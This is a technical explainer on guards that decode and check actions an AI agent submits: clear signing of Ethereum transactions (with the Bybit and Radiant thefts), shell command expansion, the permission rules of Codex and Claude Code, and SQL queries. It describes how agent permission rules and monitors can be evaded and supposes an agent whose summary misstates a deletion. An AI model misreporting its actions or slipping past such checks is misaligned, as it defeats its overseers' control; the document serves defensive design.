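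The type hash binds the fields more tightly than a selector does, because it keeps all 32 bytes and includes the field names, which a selector leaves out. If a website renamed `spender` to `refundAddress` to make the request look harmless, the digest would change and the USDC contract would reject the signature. This does not protect users from a malicious contract, because its developer can define types with misleading names.

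To verify what it is signing, the guard must receive the whole message and compute the digest itself. If the agent sends only a 32-byte digest to sign, the guard has nothing to decode.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls EIP-712 a step forward but not enough. The fields have names, but a wallet with no other information will show the amount as a long integer and the spender as a hexadecimal string. Four Pillars cites figures from Scam Sniffer, a firm that tracks this kind of theft, showing that phishing that tricked people into signing away their tokens took about 84 million dollars from 106,106 victims in 2025. In the 11 cases with losses above a million dollars, Permit and a related message called Permit2 accounted for 38 percent of the money.

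### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether, then worth 1.5 billion dollars, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The ether was in a cold wallet, which holds reserves, and several people had to sign on hardware wallets to move it. Bybit used Safe for these approvals. The owners of a Safe sign an EIP-712 message with the same main fields as `execTransaction`, including the target, value, calldata and operation.

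Four Pillars attributes the attack to the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The group broke into a Safe developer's computer, then planted code in Safe's website that activated only for Bybit's signers. The signers' computers showed a routine transfer to the hot wallet, which holds money for daily use. Their hardware wallets received a different message and couldn't show it in readable form.

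The transaction is on the public blockchain, where anyone can decode it:

| Field | Plain ether transfer to the hot wallet | Transaction that the signers approved |
|---|---|---|
| target | the hot wallet | a contract that the attackers controlled |
| value | the amount to move | 0 |
| calldata | none | a call with the selector of `transfer(address,uint256)` |
| operation | 0 | 1 |

Operation 0 is an ordinary call, and operation 1 is a delegate call, in which the wallet runs another contract's code as its own, giving that code full power over the wallet's storage. The attackers' code overwrote the stored address of the Bybit wallet's program, so from then on the wallet ran the attackers' program.

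The operation field shows the difference most directly. The attackers had named their storage-changing function `transfer`, so a decoder that trusted the selector would have wrongly reported a token transfer.

Refusing every delegate call would have stopped the theft, but it would also block Safe's legitimate batches, since MultiSend uses delegate calls too. A better rule is to permit a delegate call (operation 1) only when its target is on a short list of known contracts, which would not have included the attackers' contract.

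A decoder file written for Safe can identify a delegate call and its target, but it can't describe what an unfamiliar contract will do once it runs. With such a file, the hardware wallet's screen could not have told signers that the transaction would replace the contract's logic, a warning that Four Pillars argues could have made the attack fail. Signers would have seen "delegate call" and an unfamiliar address, which should have alarmed anyone who expected a transfer and knew what the term meant.

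Radiant Capital, a lending service, had lost about 50 million dollars in a similar way a few months earlier. Its developers saw normal-looking transactions on their computers, but according to Four Pillars, the payload sent to their hardware wallets called `transferOwnership()` and gave the attackers control of Radiant's lending pools. The developers could have detected the attack from the name of the inner function alone.

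### What an ERC-7730 file contains

Blind signing means approving a transaction without being able to read it. Clear signing replaces the unreadable bytes with fields that the wallet decodes from them. Ledger proposed a common format for this in 2024, and wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched it as an open standard on 12 May 2026. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced that the Foundation would look after the public registry of files in this format. The specification, ERC-7730, is still formally a draft.

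An ERC-7730 file has three parts. The context lists the chains and contract addresses to which the file applies. The metadata holds the project's name and constants, such as the names of numbered options. The display part has an entry for each function, with a label and a format for each argument. For the USDC approval, the important lines could look like this, simplified from the standard's own examples:

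```
context    chain 1, contract a0b8...eb48
display    approve(address spender,uint256 value)
             intent   "Approve"
             spender  format: address name
             value    format: token amount
                      "Unlimited" from 2^255 upwards
```

The wallet applies the file in this order:

1. It checks that the transaction's chain and target match the context. If they don't, it must not use the file.
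2. It removes the parameter names from each display entry, hashes what is left, and looks for the entry whose selector matches the calldata. Two entries with the same types and function name make the file invalid.
3. It decodes the arguments with the types from that entry.
4. It formats each value, using token metadata and trusted names where the file asks for them.

For the agent's transaction, the screen would show "Approve", the spender's address, and "Unlimited USDC". A person who had agreed to 50 USDC would have good reason to refuse. A rule-based guard can check the integer directly, without the "Unlimited" label.

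Typed messages work much the same way, except that the wallet compares the full type hash and the domain. The format can't run arbitrary code. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*, by a group that checks contracts' published source code, explains that a full programming language would be too dangerous for wallets, which need to stay small and isolated. Its guess is that the format can still handle "maybe 99%" of cases.

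A decoding tool can also fail to convert amounts into readable units. When Collins ran the Aave deposit through a tool called clearsig, the tool correctly identified the service, the function and the recipient, but displayed the amount as 1000000 instead of 1 USDC.

### When the file is wrong

The main objection to clear signing is that a signer who can't read the bytes must now trust whatever the file's author chose to display. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* makes this criticism of ABIs, since a malicious contract can publish a deceptive one, but it also applies to ERC-7730 files. Even when the wallet decodes every byte correctly, a file can mislead the signer by labeling a withdrawal "Claim rewards", giving the wrong unit, or marking an argument as never visible.

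Even an honest author can write a misleading summary. The specification includes an example for Permit2, which lets one signature cover several tokens. The message has two kinds of date: `expiration`, when the spender's permission ends, and `sigDeadline`, the last moment to submit the signature. The example's summary is "Approve {spender} to spend multiple tokens until {sigDeadline}". If the signature is valid for half an hour and the permission for a year, the summary will give the permission's end as half an hour away. The example also has a list of fields that labels both dates correctly, but the specification allows a wallet to show only the summary.

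A guard should therefore base its decision on all the decoded arguments, not on the sentence. It should also get the file from a source the agent can't influence.

Tying each file to a chain and contract answers part of the objection. As long as the wallet checks the context, nobody can apply the reassuring file for USDC to a thief's contract. But the thief can write a new file for that contract, with accurate context. Publication in the registry proves little either. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, the Ethereum project's tutorial, describes automatic checks of a file's structure and its agreement with the ABI, as well as screening by maintainers, but states that inclusion implies neither audit nor endorsement. *Implement ERC-7730* warns wallet developers that the registry can contain malicious entries by design.

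### Attestations, and whom a wallet trusts

A second standard, ERC-8176, is intended to remedy this by having an auditor review a file and sign a statement that the file faithfully describes the contract. The auditor signs a hash of the file, which according to PyPI's *clearsig* is the Keccak-256 digest of the file in the canonical JSON form of RFC 8785, so changing a single label voids the attestation.

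The first draft, described in the forum thread *ERC-8176*, put the signatures inside the file. Later versions use the Ethereum Attestation Service, a general system for signed statements that also lets an auditor revoke a statement on the blockchain. A wallet maker can build in the addresses of the auditors it trusts. Sourcify explains that a wallet could accept only files with an attestation from Ledger and Cyfrin, the security firm where Collins works, and that it should also check for revocations. The signed hash also protects the file in transit.

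Each wallet sets its own policy, so the same transaction may be readable in one wallet and not in another. An agent's guard usually deals with a limited set of services, so a stricter policy is practical. The guard's owner can approve a list of contracts, review each contract's file, and store the hash of the reviewed version.

The standard's developers still disagree about several points. A contract may change after an auditor has attested to its file. One participant in the ERC-8176 thread thinks it is unfair to expect auditors to watch for such changes forever, and proposes that the file record where the contract's replaceable parts are so the wallet can check whether they have changed. Another asks how a wallet should treat authors who attest to their own files, and suggests displaying "published by the project" instead of "verified".

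Developers also disagree about what should happen after a revocation. In the longer thread *EIP-7730*, one developer argued that nothing else is needed, because a wallet that finds no valid attestation refuses to clear-sign. Alex Forshtat, who co-wrote the specification, replied that this treats a contract known to be malicious like one that nobody has reviewed, and he proposed a separate "removed - malicious" state. His point seems right to me, because signers need to know when a contract is malicious so that they can refuse to sign, whereas an unknown contract may only call for caution.

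### Coverage and wallet support

On 7 May 2026, just before the launch, the registry held 346 files from 44 protocols, according to Four Pillars. They included large services such as Uniswap, Aave, Lido, Tether and Safe. For comparison, Sourcify's *clear signing launch* mentions a collection of over 28 million contracts with verified source code. This comparison understates coverage, because one file can apply to many contracts and most contracts see little use. Still, an agent that tries new services will often meet contracts without a file. *ERC*, a rival proposal for on-chain clear signing, argues that curated registries can't keep up with the many small contracts that developers deploy every day.

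Attestations may be scarcer than files. Cyfrin has published a first round, but Four Pillars notes that auditors have no specific financial incentive to issue them. *ERC-8283* proposes a registry on the blockchain that anyone could write to. This would make publishing easier, but trust would still depend on attestations, and the registry would not add reviewers to issue them.

Wallet support also varies:

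| Wallet | Support for ERC-7730 |
|---|---|
| Trezor | Model T, Safe 3, Safe 5 and Safe 7 with firmware 2.12.4 or later; the device itself decodes the calldata |
| Ledger | in its own app through WalletConnect; in other companies' wallets only if they have an agreement with Ledger |
| Ambire | Sourcify lists a live implementation |

MetaMask, a popular software wallet, takes part in the working group, but Sourcify's list of live implementations doesn't include it. WalletConnect, which links wallets to applications, plans to count clear signing in a wallet's favour during certification. A Trezor still shows a hash and a warning for a contract without a file, so a user may see both readable and unreadable requests in the same session.

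It also matters where the decoding happens, because a software wallet on a compromised computer can display false information even when the decoding file is correct. Hardware wallets avoid this, but a hardware wallet with no network connection can't fetch new files or check for revocations. Collins says the working group is developing a way to get files to these offline devices.

Looking up a file can also reveal what the user is doing. Protos' *Ledger’s SDK snitched users’ transaction data and device info* reports that Ledger's standard software for wallet developers sent transaction details to Ledger's servers by default. Ledger's security team replied that the files are too big for the device, that finding the right one requires those details, and that Ledger keeps none of the data. A guard can avoid the lookup by storing a local copy of the registry, and clearsig supports this.

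### Solana

ERC-7730 covers Ethereum-type contract calls and EIP-712 messages, so it doesn't help with transactions on Solana, another large blockchain. Collins counts Drift Protocol, a Solana exchange, among the recent victims of approvals that people couldn't read.

A Solana transaction contains a list of accounts and one or more instructions. Each instruction identifies a program, the accounts it will use, and a string of bytes whose format the program defines. Many developers use a framework called Anchor, which normally marks each instruction with eight bytes instead of Ethereum's four, making accidental collisions very unlikely. Anchor can also publish a description of a program's instructions, but like an ABI, this description can be missing, outdated or misleading. To decode an instruction, a wallet therefore needs either built-in support for the program or a description from a trusted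 source.

Solana's token instructions store some facts differently from Ethereum's. The basic approval includes only an amount, as on Ethereum. A "checked" version also includes the number of decimals, which the decoder can read from the bytes and rely on because the token program rejects the instruction if that number is wrong. Payments go to a token account rather than a person's main address, so the decoder may have to look up who owns the account.

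Newer Solana transactions can also replace an account's address with a position in a table stored on the blockchain. The signed bytes then don't contain the address, so an offline device can't determine it, and a guard has to read the table through a server that the agent doesn't control.

Other blockchains tie the description more closely to the transaction. According to *Why Some Blockchains Hide What You Sign*, by Tangem, another wallet maker, Polkadot publishes machine-readable metadata for every type of call. The full metadata exceeds 200 kilobytes, which is too much for a small device, so the wallet receives only the relevant part. This part comes with a cryptographic proof that it belongs to the whole, and the blockchain verifies this. A false description would make the transaction fail, whereas an Ethereum contract executes its calldata regardless of which file the wallet used to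 display it.

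## Reading shell commands and database queries

A contract call that contains other calls gives the position and length of each one, so a decoder can find them all before anything runs. Shell commands are harder to read. The shell, the program that runs typed commands on Linux and macOS, rewrites parts of a command before running it, and the result can depend on the files in a folder or on another program's output. Suppose an agent that maintains Anna's website summarizes its next action as "Clearing the build cache" and submits this command:

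```
rm -r $BUILD/cache
```

The program `rm` deletes files, and the option `-r` makes it delete a folder and everything inside it. `$BUILD` stands for the value of a variable, and that value isn't in the command's bytes.

### What the shell does before a program starts

The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, published by The Open Group (2024), sets out what a shell does with a command:

1. It splits the text into words and operators, such as `|` and `;`, and parses these into commands.
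2. It expands the words. `~` becomes the user's home folder, `$BUILD` becomes the variable's value, and `$(date)` becomes the output of the program `date`.
3. It splits the expanded results into separate words, replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files, and removes quotation marks.
4. It opens any files that the command redirects input from or output to.
5. It starts the program with the resulting list of arguments.

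The bytes of Anna's command can therefore lead to different deletions:

| Value of `BUILD` | What `rm -r` deletes |
|---|---|
| `/home/anna/site` | `/home/anna/site/cache` |
| `/home/anna/my site` | `/home/anna/my` and `site/cache` |
| not set | `/cache`, at the top level of the disk |

The second row has two paths because the shell splits the value at its space. According to GNU's manual for Bash, a widely used shell, this splitting applies only to results outside double quotes. The third row shows the more notorious mistake. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, mention a script for the games platform Steam that wiped users' hard drives because of a misunderstanding about expansion.

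Expansion can also run programs. In `echo $(date)`, the shell runs `date` first, then passes its output to `echo`. Any program could take the place of `date`, so a guard that approves the line because `echo` is harmless could let a harmful program run. Redirection causes a similar problem. In `ls > out.txt`, `ls` only lists files, and the shell doesn't pass it `> out.txt` as an argument. Before `ls` starts, the shell creates `out.txt`, or empties it if it already exists.

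### Passing an argument list instead

Programs don't need a shell to start. The operating system can start one directly from a list of separate strings:

```
["rm", "-r", "/home/anna/site/cache"]
```

Nothing splits or expands these strings, so the program receives exactly the arguments that the guard read. If the agent put `$BUILD/cache` in the list, `rm` would look for a folder literally named `$BUILD` and probably report that it doesn't exist. (Windows programs receive a single string and split it themselves, so the guard also needs to know how each program does this.)

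The guard still has to determine what the arguments mean, because each program interprets its own options. In `git log -n 5`, `-n` takes a number, and the command shows the last five recorded changes to a project. In `sort -n 5`, `-n` means "sort numerically" and takes no value, so `5` is a file name. Many programs also accept `-rf` as short for `-r -f`, and a file whose name starts with a hyphen can look like an option. Most standard programs treat `--` as the end of the options, so a guard can require it before any list of paths.

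An argument list doesn't fully determine the action either. The name `git` could refer to any program file with that name, a relative path depends on the working folder, and many programs change their behaviour according to environment variables. The guard has to set the program file, working folder and environment variables, and include the relevant ones in the effect descriptor.

### What a faithful shell parser requires

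Many agents submit shell text because it lets them combine programs in one line. Research on verifying the installation scripts of Debian, a Linux distribution, shows how hard this text is to parse in full. These scripts run with administrator rights when someone installs or removes a package. *Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) presents a parser for them.

Parsers for most programming languages first cut the text into tokens and then arrange them into a tree. In the shell, the first step depends on the second. The word `for` starts a loop at the beginning of a command, but in `ls for` it is a file name. Morbig first tries the word as a keyword. If that produces a syntax error, it goes back and treats the word as an ordinary one.

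Aliases cause a worse problem. The shell replaces an alias with other text before parsing, and a script can define aliases while it runs. *Parsing [S]hell* (Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2018) gives a script in which the validity of a later line depends on whether an unknown program succeeds, which makes parsing undecidable in general. Morbig therefore accepts alias definitions only at the top level of a script, outside conditions and loops, according to Debian's *morbig(1)*.

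This restriction rarely matters in practice. In *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017) found only two alias definitions in 31,521 scripts, both at the top level. The command `eval`, which builds a command from text at run time, appeared 42 times in 30 scripts. Their parser accepted 31,484 of the scripts, or 99.88 percent.

A parser can accept a script and still build the wrong tree. To make Morbig easier to check, its developers copied the grammar from the standard and needed only about 250 lines of their own code to handle the shell's irregularities. Bash has about 5,000 such lines, by their count. Even so, in their 2018 slides, Régis-Gianas and Treinen ask whether they trust Morbig yet and answer "Of course NO!"

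A correct tree doesn't give the value of `$BUILD`. To find it, the guard needs the shell's semantics, the rules for what each construct does. Greenberg and Blatt wrote these rules as a working shell called Smoosh. Its model tracks variables, functions, aliases, the working folder and running jobs, and makes 40 kinds of request to the operating system. Smoosh can also run in a simulated system, where it shows every step of an expansion. Given a description of Anna's environment, such a tool could work out the path in her command without deleting anything. But the simulation can't run external programs, so it couldn't supply the output of one inside `$(...)`.

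Shells can also interpret the same command differently. In Greenberg and Blatt's 418 tests from the official POSIX suite, Smoosh failed none, Bash failed 4, dash failed 20 and mksh failed 35. Some differences are legitimate, because the standard leaves many behaviours unspecified. A guard that models one shell perfectly can therefore misread a command that runs in another.

Static analysis, which examines a script without running it, faces the same obstacles. *ABash*, a static analyzer for Bash, has found real bugs, but *ShellFuzzer* (2024) notes that it may miss bugs and give false warnings because the language is so dynamic.

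### Reading a small part of the language

A guard can avoid most of these problems by decoding only commands that need no expansion:

1. **Parse the whole text.** The guard builds a syntax tree using the grammar of the shell that the agent expects. If parsing fails, it returns "unresolved".
2. **Accept a few constructs.** It accepts commands made of plain words and literal quoted text, joined by `|`, `&&`, `||` or `;`. Variables, substitutions, file name patterns, redirections, loops and everything else make the command unresolved.
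3. **Find each program.** It matches the first word of each command to a program file at a fixed location.
4. **Interpret the arguments.** It looks up the program in a table of known options. An unknown program or option makes the command unresolved.
5. **Write the effect descriptor.** It records the effect of every command in the line. If any part is unresolved, the whole line is too.

The guard can then start the programs itself from the argument lists and connect them as the operators require. No shell parses the text again, so none can interpret it differently from the guard.

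Unknown options must make a command unresolved because the guard can't tell whether the next word is the option's value or a file. Here are some possible entries in the program table:

| Program | Accepted arguments | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|
| `git log` | `--oneline`, `-n` and a number | reads the project's history |
| `less` | none | displays its input |
| `find` | a folder, `-name` and a literal pattern | lists matching paths |
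| `rm` | `-r`, `-f`, `--`, literal paths | deletes the paths, and with `-r` everything beneath them |

The entry for `find` leaves out its options for deleting files and running other programs. Jeannerod and colleagues wrote similar specifications for their analysis, listing each command's legal options, their alternative names and how many values each option takes.

About 87 percent of the Debian scripts used only commands that appeared in more than 100 scripts, which suggests that a table of moderate size could cover most of them. Agents use a different mix of programs, though, and some common ones don't belong in the table. For example, `npm test` runs whatever command a project's settings file specifies, and the agent may have just edited that file.

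The parser also has to account for the operators that join commands. With `||`, the second command runs only if the first fails, so a record that lists both may include an effect that never happens. That error is safe for a guard that checks each listed effect against a set of forbidden ones. With `cd site; rm -r cache`, the deletion runs even if the shell can't enter `site`, so it could delete a different `cache` folder. With `&&` in place of `;`, the deletion runs only if `cd` succeeds, so a guard can resolve the relative path. It should treat the path in the `;` version as unresolved.

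Arguments can also arrive through a pipe. Régis-Gianas and Treinen describe a Debian script that searched the mail settings folder for items of size zero and passed their names to `rm` through `xargs`, a program that turns its input into arguments. The maintainer had probably assumed that folders never have size zero, but on one user's file system they did, and removing the package failed. The names to delete weren't in the command, so a guard should treat this use of `xargs` as unresolved.

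### A command that resolves and one that doesn't

Suppose Anna asks what has changed on her site recently, and the agent submits:

```
git log --oneline -n 5 | less
```

The tree has two commands joined by a pipe, and every word is plain. The table identifies `5` as the value of `-n`, so the guard can write:

```
1  /usr/bin/git    read the last 5 changes in /home/anna/site
2  /usr/bin/less   display the output of 1
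files changed: none
```

This record is correct only under certain conditions. Git reads settings from the project, and some of them name helper programs for Git to start, so the guard has to control or check those settings before it treats `git log` as a read. The `less` program normally lets the person at the keyboard open an editor or run a shell command. The guard should turn these features off by setting the environment variable `LESSSECURE` to 1 when it starts `less`.

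Now suppose the agent submits the deletion again, this time with quotation marks:

```
rm -r "$BUILD/cache"
```

The quotation marks prevent a space in the value from splitting the path, but they don't help if `BUILD` has no value. The parser finds a variable inside the path, so the guard returns "unresolved: path depends on `BUILD`". The agent can then resubmit the command with a literal path, which the guard can check against Anna's request.

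A guard that starts the program in an environment it controls could look up the variable instead. It would find no value, compute the path `/cache`, and record the deletion of a top-level folder, which doesn't match the agent's summary. The computed path is reliable only if nothing changes the variable between the lookup and the deletion.

The Open Group's standard also defines `${BUILD:?}`, which produces an error if the variable is unset or empty and makes a non-interactive shell exit. Without the colon, `${BUILD?}` produces an error only if the variable is unset. Neither form helps if the variable contains the wrong folder, so the guard still needs its value.

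### How Codex and Claude Code read commands

Two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, apply parts of this procedure. The pages describing their checks are undated. OpenAI describes Codex's checks in *Rules* and labels the feature experimental. Anthropic's documentation includes changes up to version 2.1.292 of Claude Code.

Codex rules match the beginning of a command's argument list. For example, a rule for `["gh", "pr", "view"]` covers commands that view a proposed code change on GitHub. A rule can forbid a command, have Codex ask the user first, or allow the command to run outside Codex's sandbox, which is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a running program. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest.

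When the agent submits shell text, Codex parses it with the tree-sitter library. If the text contains only simple commands made of plain words and joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, Codex checks each command separately, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't also allow a deletion after it. If the text contains a variable, substitution, redirection, file name pattern or loop, Codex applies its rules to the whole shell invocation instead.

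When Codex leaves a script whole, narrow rules that allow commands are still safe because they won't match the whole invocation. But a rule that allowed every invocation starting with `bash -lc` would be unsafe, because it would permit any script that Codex leaves whole. Rules that forbid a program may not match when the program is inside an unsplit script, and Codex then has to rely on its default approval settings and sandbox.

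Claude Code parses a shell command before matching it against its rules, which are text patterns where `*` stands for any characters. It splits compound commands into parts and removes a fixed set of wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another program with a time limit. The command runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. Rules that deny a command or require a prompt also apply to parts inside substitutions and loops.

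| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule matches | a list of words | text with wildcards |
| Variables and substitutions | leaves the script whole | checks nested commands against deny and ask rules |
| Redirections | leaves the script whole | checks the file against its rules for reading or editing |
| Text it can't split | applies rules to the whole invocation | doesn't treat it as read-only |

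Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only commands, and its exceptions show how much a program table has to cover. `ps aux` lists running programs, but adding the letter `e` prints their environment variables, which may contain passwords, so Claude Code asks for approval first. It normally also asks when `find` appears with an unquoted file name pattern, because the shell could replace the pattern with a file name that looks like `-delete`. It also asks when a command changes folder and then runs `git`, because Git can run programs specified in the new folder. Commands longer than 10,000 characters always need approval.

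The documentation also shows why matching text is weaker than parsing. In Claude Code, the rule `ls*` matches `lsof`, a program that lists open files, as well as `ls`. With an argument list, the first word must match exactly, so `ls` doesn't match `lsof`. Anthropic calls text patterns that restrict a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub can miss requests that put an option first, use a different protocol or take the address from a variable. It also can't catch an allowed address that redirects to another site. Anthropic says a rule that denies a command covers its usual form but isn't a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox for that purpose.

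### Reading a database query

SQL, the main language for database queries, is easier to read because the database parses a whole statement before executing it. It has no equivalent of the shell's expansion. Suppose a user asks an agent to change the address of customer 318, and the agent submits:

```
UPDATE customers SET address = '12 Hill Road' WHERE id = 318
```

From the syntax tree, the guard can extract:

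```
statement   change existing rows
table       customers
column      address
new value   12 Hill Road
filter      id = 318
```

If the database's own records show that `id` is unique, the guard can also confirm that the statement changes at most one customer. Without the filter, the statement would change every customer. Checking only that a filter exists isn't enough, because a filter can match every row. For changes to a single record, the guard can require the filter to compare a unique column with a literal value.

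The guard should use the grammar of the database that will run the query. In PostgreSQL, double quotes enclose the name of a column or table, while MySQL by default treats double-quoted text as a string. The filter `name = "city"` compares two columns in PostgreSQL but looks for the text "city" in MySQL. The library *libpg_query* lets other programs use PostgreSQL's own parser. The parser's version should match the server's, and the guard should keep any session settings that affect parsing fixed.

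The guard has to examine the whole tree, not just the first keyword. PostgreSQL allows a `WITH` clause to contain statements that change or delete rows, even if the main statement is a `SELECT`, which normally only reads data. The guard also has to determine which table a name refers to, because PostgreSQL searches a configurable list of schemas (named groups of tables) when a name doesn't include one. The guard can require every table name to include its schema.

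A function call can turn a read into a write. For example, `SELECT nextval('invoice_number')` takes the next number from a counter, which could leave a gap in a company's invoices. Other functions can change tables or contact other systems, and a function's name doesn't reliably indicate what it does. The guard should therefore resolve only a short list of functions, such as `count` and `lower`, and treat all others as unresolved.

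A query can have effects that don't appear in its syntax tree. A trigger is code that the database runs when a row changes, and it can change other tables. A cascade can delete a customer's orders when a query deletes the customer. The guard can find both by reading the database's list of triggers and table relationships.

Prepared statements leave the guard less text to interpret. The program sends the query with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so the database never reads a value as SQL. This resembles starting a program from an argument list. PostgreSQL also accepts only one statement per prepared query. If an agent needs just a few kinds of query, the developer can write them in advance and let the agent choose only the values.

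### Adding a restricted role

A database role is an account with specific permissions. In PostgreSQL, the agent's role could have only these permissions on the customer table:

```
GRANT SELECT (id, address), UPDATE (address)
ON customers TO agent;
```

The role can read customer numbers and addresses and change addresses, but it can't delete customers. If the guard misread a deletion as a harmless query, the database would still reject it. This only works if the agent can't switch to a more powerful role and doesn't own the table, because PostgreSQL gives owners additional rights.

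The role's permissions don't ensure that the agent chose the right customer. If the agent wrote 381 instead of 318, the database would accept the change, because the role is allowed to update any address. A guard that extracts the filter and compares it with the user's request would catch the mistake. Row-level security can limit the role to certain customers, but the agent could still choose the wrong one among them.

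Limiting a program's privileges has the same advantages and gaps for shell commands:

| Problem | Parsing | Limited privileges |
|---|---|---|
| wrong file or customer within the permitted area | catches it if the guard compares the target with the request | allow it |
| program reads a secret file without naming it | can miss it | block it if the file is outside the permitted area |
| parser misreads a command | misses it | still enforce the limits |
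| permitted program sends private data to a permitted site | may catch it if the arguments show the data | allow it |

A database role can sometimes cause changes that its own privileges don't allow. Some PostgreSQL functions run with the rights of their owner instead of the role that calls them, and every role can call new functions by default. An administrator should remove the agent's access to functions it doesn't need. PostgreSQL also carries out cascades with the rights of the affected table's owner, so a role that may delete customers can delete their orders through a cascade, even without permission to delete orders directly.

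For coding agents, a sandbox also makes a strict parser more practical. Slides from a UT Austin course distinguish the limits that the operating system enforces from the rules about when an agent must ask for approval, and attribute "prompt fatigue" to the approval rules. If every command with a variable or loop needed approval, a developer might see dozens of prompts an hour and start accepting them without reading. A sandbox that limits writing to a disposable copy of the project and blocks the network can let many commands that the parser can't resolve run without a prompt. The parser can then be used mainly for commands that need to act outside the sandbox, such as publishing the finished website.

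## What to do when the bytes cannot be fully decoded

Some actions stay unresolved however good the parser is. The shell parser couldn't read `rm -r "$BUILD/cache"` because it lacked one value, and the agent could fix that by writing out the path. Other gaps are harder to close, and the remedy depends on the cause:

| Cause | Example | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| missing schema | a contract whose developer never published its interface | types inferred from the contract's code |
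| field absent from the bytes | a message that contains only a hash | the original values, which the guard checks against the hash |
| encrypted content | a token transfer with a hidden amount | the key, or a chance to repeat the encryption |
| a program | a script that the agent has just written | analysis of that script, or limits on what it can reach |

### Fields that the bytes leave out

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) sells readable names for addresses. Before buying a name, the buyer sends a single hash computed from the name, the owner's address and a secret. Sourcify's *We tried to fix blind signing, here's what we learned* uses this call to show the limits of decoding. A guard with the right ABI will correctly report the 32-byte hash, but it can't report the name because the name isn't in the bytes.

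The agent can give the guard the name, address and secret separately. The guard computes their hash itself and compares it with the one in the call. A match is strong evidence that the call's hash was made from these values, even though the agent supplied them, because finding different values with the same hash is infeasible. The guard can then check the name against the user's request.

Older Bitcoin signatures left out a more expensive field. A Bitcoin transaction spends the outputs of earlier transactions. Each input identifies an earlier output by its transaction's hash and its position, but doesn't include the amount. Any money that the new outputs don't claim goes to the miner:

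fee = total of the inputs − total of the outputs.

*BIP 143* (Lau and Wuille, 2016) includes a test transaction with outputs of 1.1234 and 2.2345 bitcoins. Its inputs are worth 6.25 and 6 bitcoins, so the fee is 8.8921 bitcoins. An offline signing device that receives only the transaction can't tell this fee from one of a few cents.

Under the original rules, the signature didn't cover the input amounts, so a malicious computer could send the device a false amount and still get a valid signature. The device could guard against this by requesting each earlier transaction in full, checking its hash and reading the amount from it. Lau and Wuille considered this a big obstacle for small offline wallets.

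BIP 143 adds the amount to the data that the device signs. The device can now accept the amount from an untrusted computer, because a false amount makes the signature invalid and no money moves. The same fix works for any missing field that the executor can check. The signed bytes include the value, and the executor rejects the action if the value is wrong.

The repair applies only to inputs of the newer "segregated witness" type, and each of their signatures covers only its own input's amount. In the test transaction, the 6.25-bitcoin input is the older type, so neither signature covers its amount. Taproot, a later upgrade, introduced signatures that normally cover the amounts of all inputs.

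### Encrypted content

Some tokens encrypt transfer amounts so that the public can't read them on the blockchain. In April 2026, version 2 of the ERC-7730 format for wallet display files added a way to describe how a wallet can decrypt such fields, according to Four Pillars. The guard can use this to read the amount only if it has access to the decryption key.

Without the decryption key, the guard may still be able to verify a claimed amount. Many encryption schemes combine the message with a random number. If the agent supplies both, the guard can repeat the encryption and compare the result with the bytes in the call. In a simpler design, the agent submits the readable content, and the guard checks it and then encrypts it. If the agent receives a file that someone else encrypted, the guard may be unable to use either method, and can then record only facts such as the file's size and destination.

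### Why no parser can decide what every program does

A guard may have every byte of a program and a perfect grammar for its language and still be unable to determine what the program will do. Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953, and it covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

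Suppose someone claims to have a checker that always correctly decides whether a program deletes Anna's photos. Take any program p and any input x, and write this new program:

```
run p on x, with no access to files
delete Anna's photos
```

The new program reaches its second line only if p finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether p finishes on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input. If one could, a program could apply it to its own text, then run forever if the algorithm predicted that it would finish and stop if the algorithm predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

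The argument also works for properties that have nothing to do with photos. The second line can be any behaviour that has the property, as long as a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks that property. If such a program has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.

The theorem concerns programs with unlimited time and memory. Ethereum's gas limit ensures that every call stops, so a guard could in theory try every case, but a single 256-bit argument has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, which is far too many to try. Running one call against one known state takes little compute, so simulation is a useful source of evidence.

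### Why many particular programs can still be checked

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives a correct answer. It doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "unresolved" and is correct the rest of the time. Suppose Anna asks her agent to archive her photos, and it submits this Python script:

```
for name in os.listdir("photos"):
    os.rename("photos/" + name, "archive/" + name)
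```

The guard can determine the script's effect even though it doesn't have the file names. The loop runs once for each name in the folder, and the script only lists and renames files. `os.listdir` returns names without folder paths, so every source path is directly inside `photos` and every destination is directly inside `archive`. The guard can therefore report in the effect descriptor that the script moves everything in `photos` to `archive`. It should add that, on Linux, the script replaces any file in `archive` with the same name, which Anna may not expect.

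If the script instead downloaded more code and ran it, the guard would have to return "unresolved".

Linux uses this approach for eBPF, which lets applications load small programs into the kernel. A verifier checks that each program finishes and accesses only permitted memory. It rejects some harmless programs because it can't prove they are safe, and developers have to rewrite them. An agent can also rewrite a rejected action so that it can be checked, for example by replacing a general script with a list of file operations.

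### Recovering a missing interface

When a contract has no published interface, the guard can look up the call's selector in a database or infer the argument types from the contract's code.

Sourcify runs the largest open lookup service, which combines several older databases. The service was answering over 7 million requests a day by December 2025 (Sourcify, 2025). Sourcify's *Spam or Legit?* counted 4.7 million signatures in October 2025, of which 1.9 million didn't come from contracts with verified source code. It also found collisions for 2,789 selectors.

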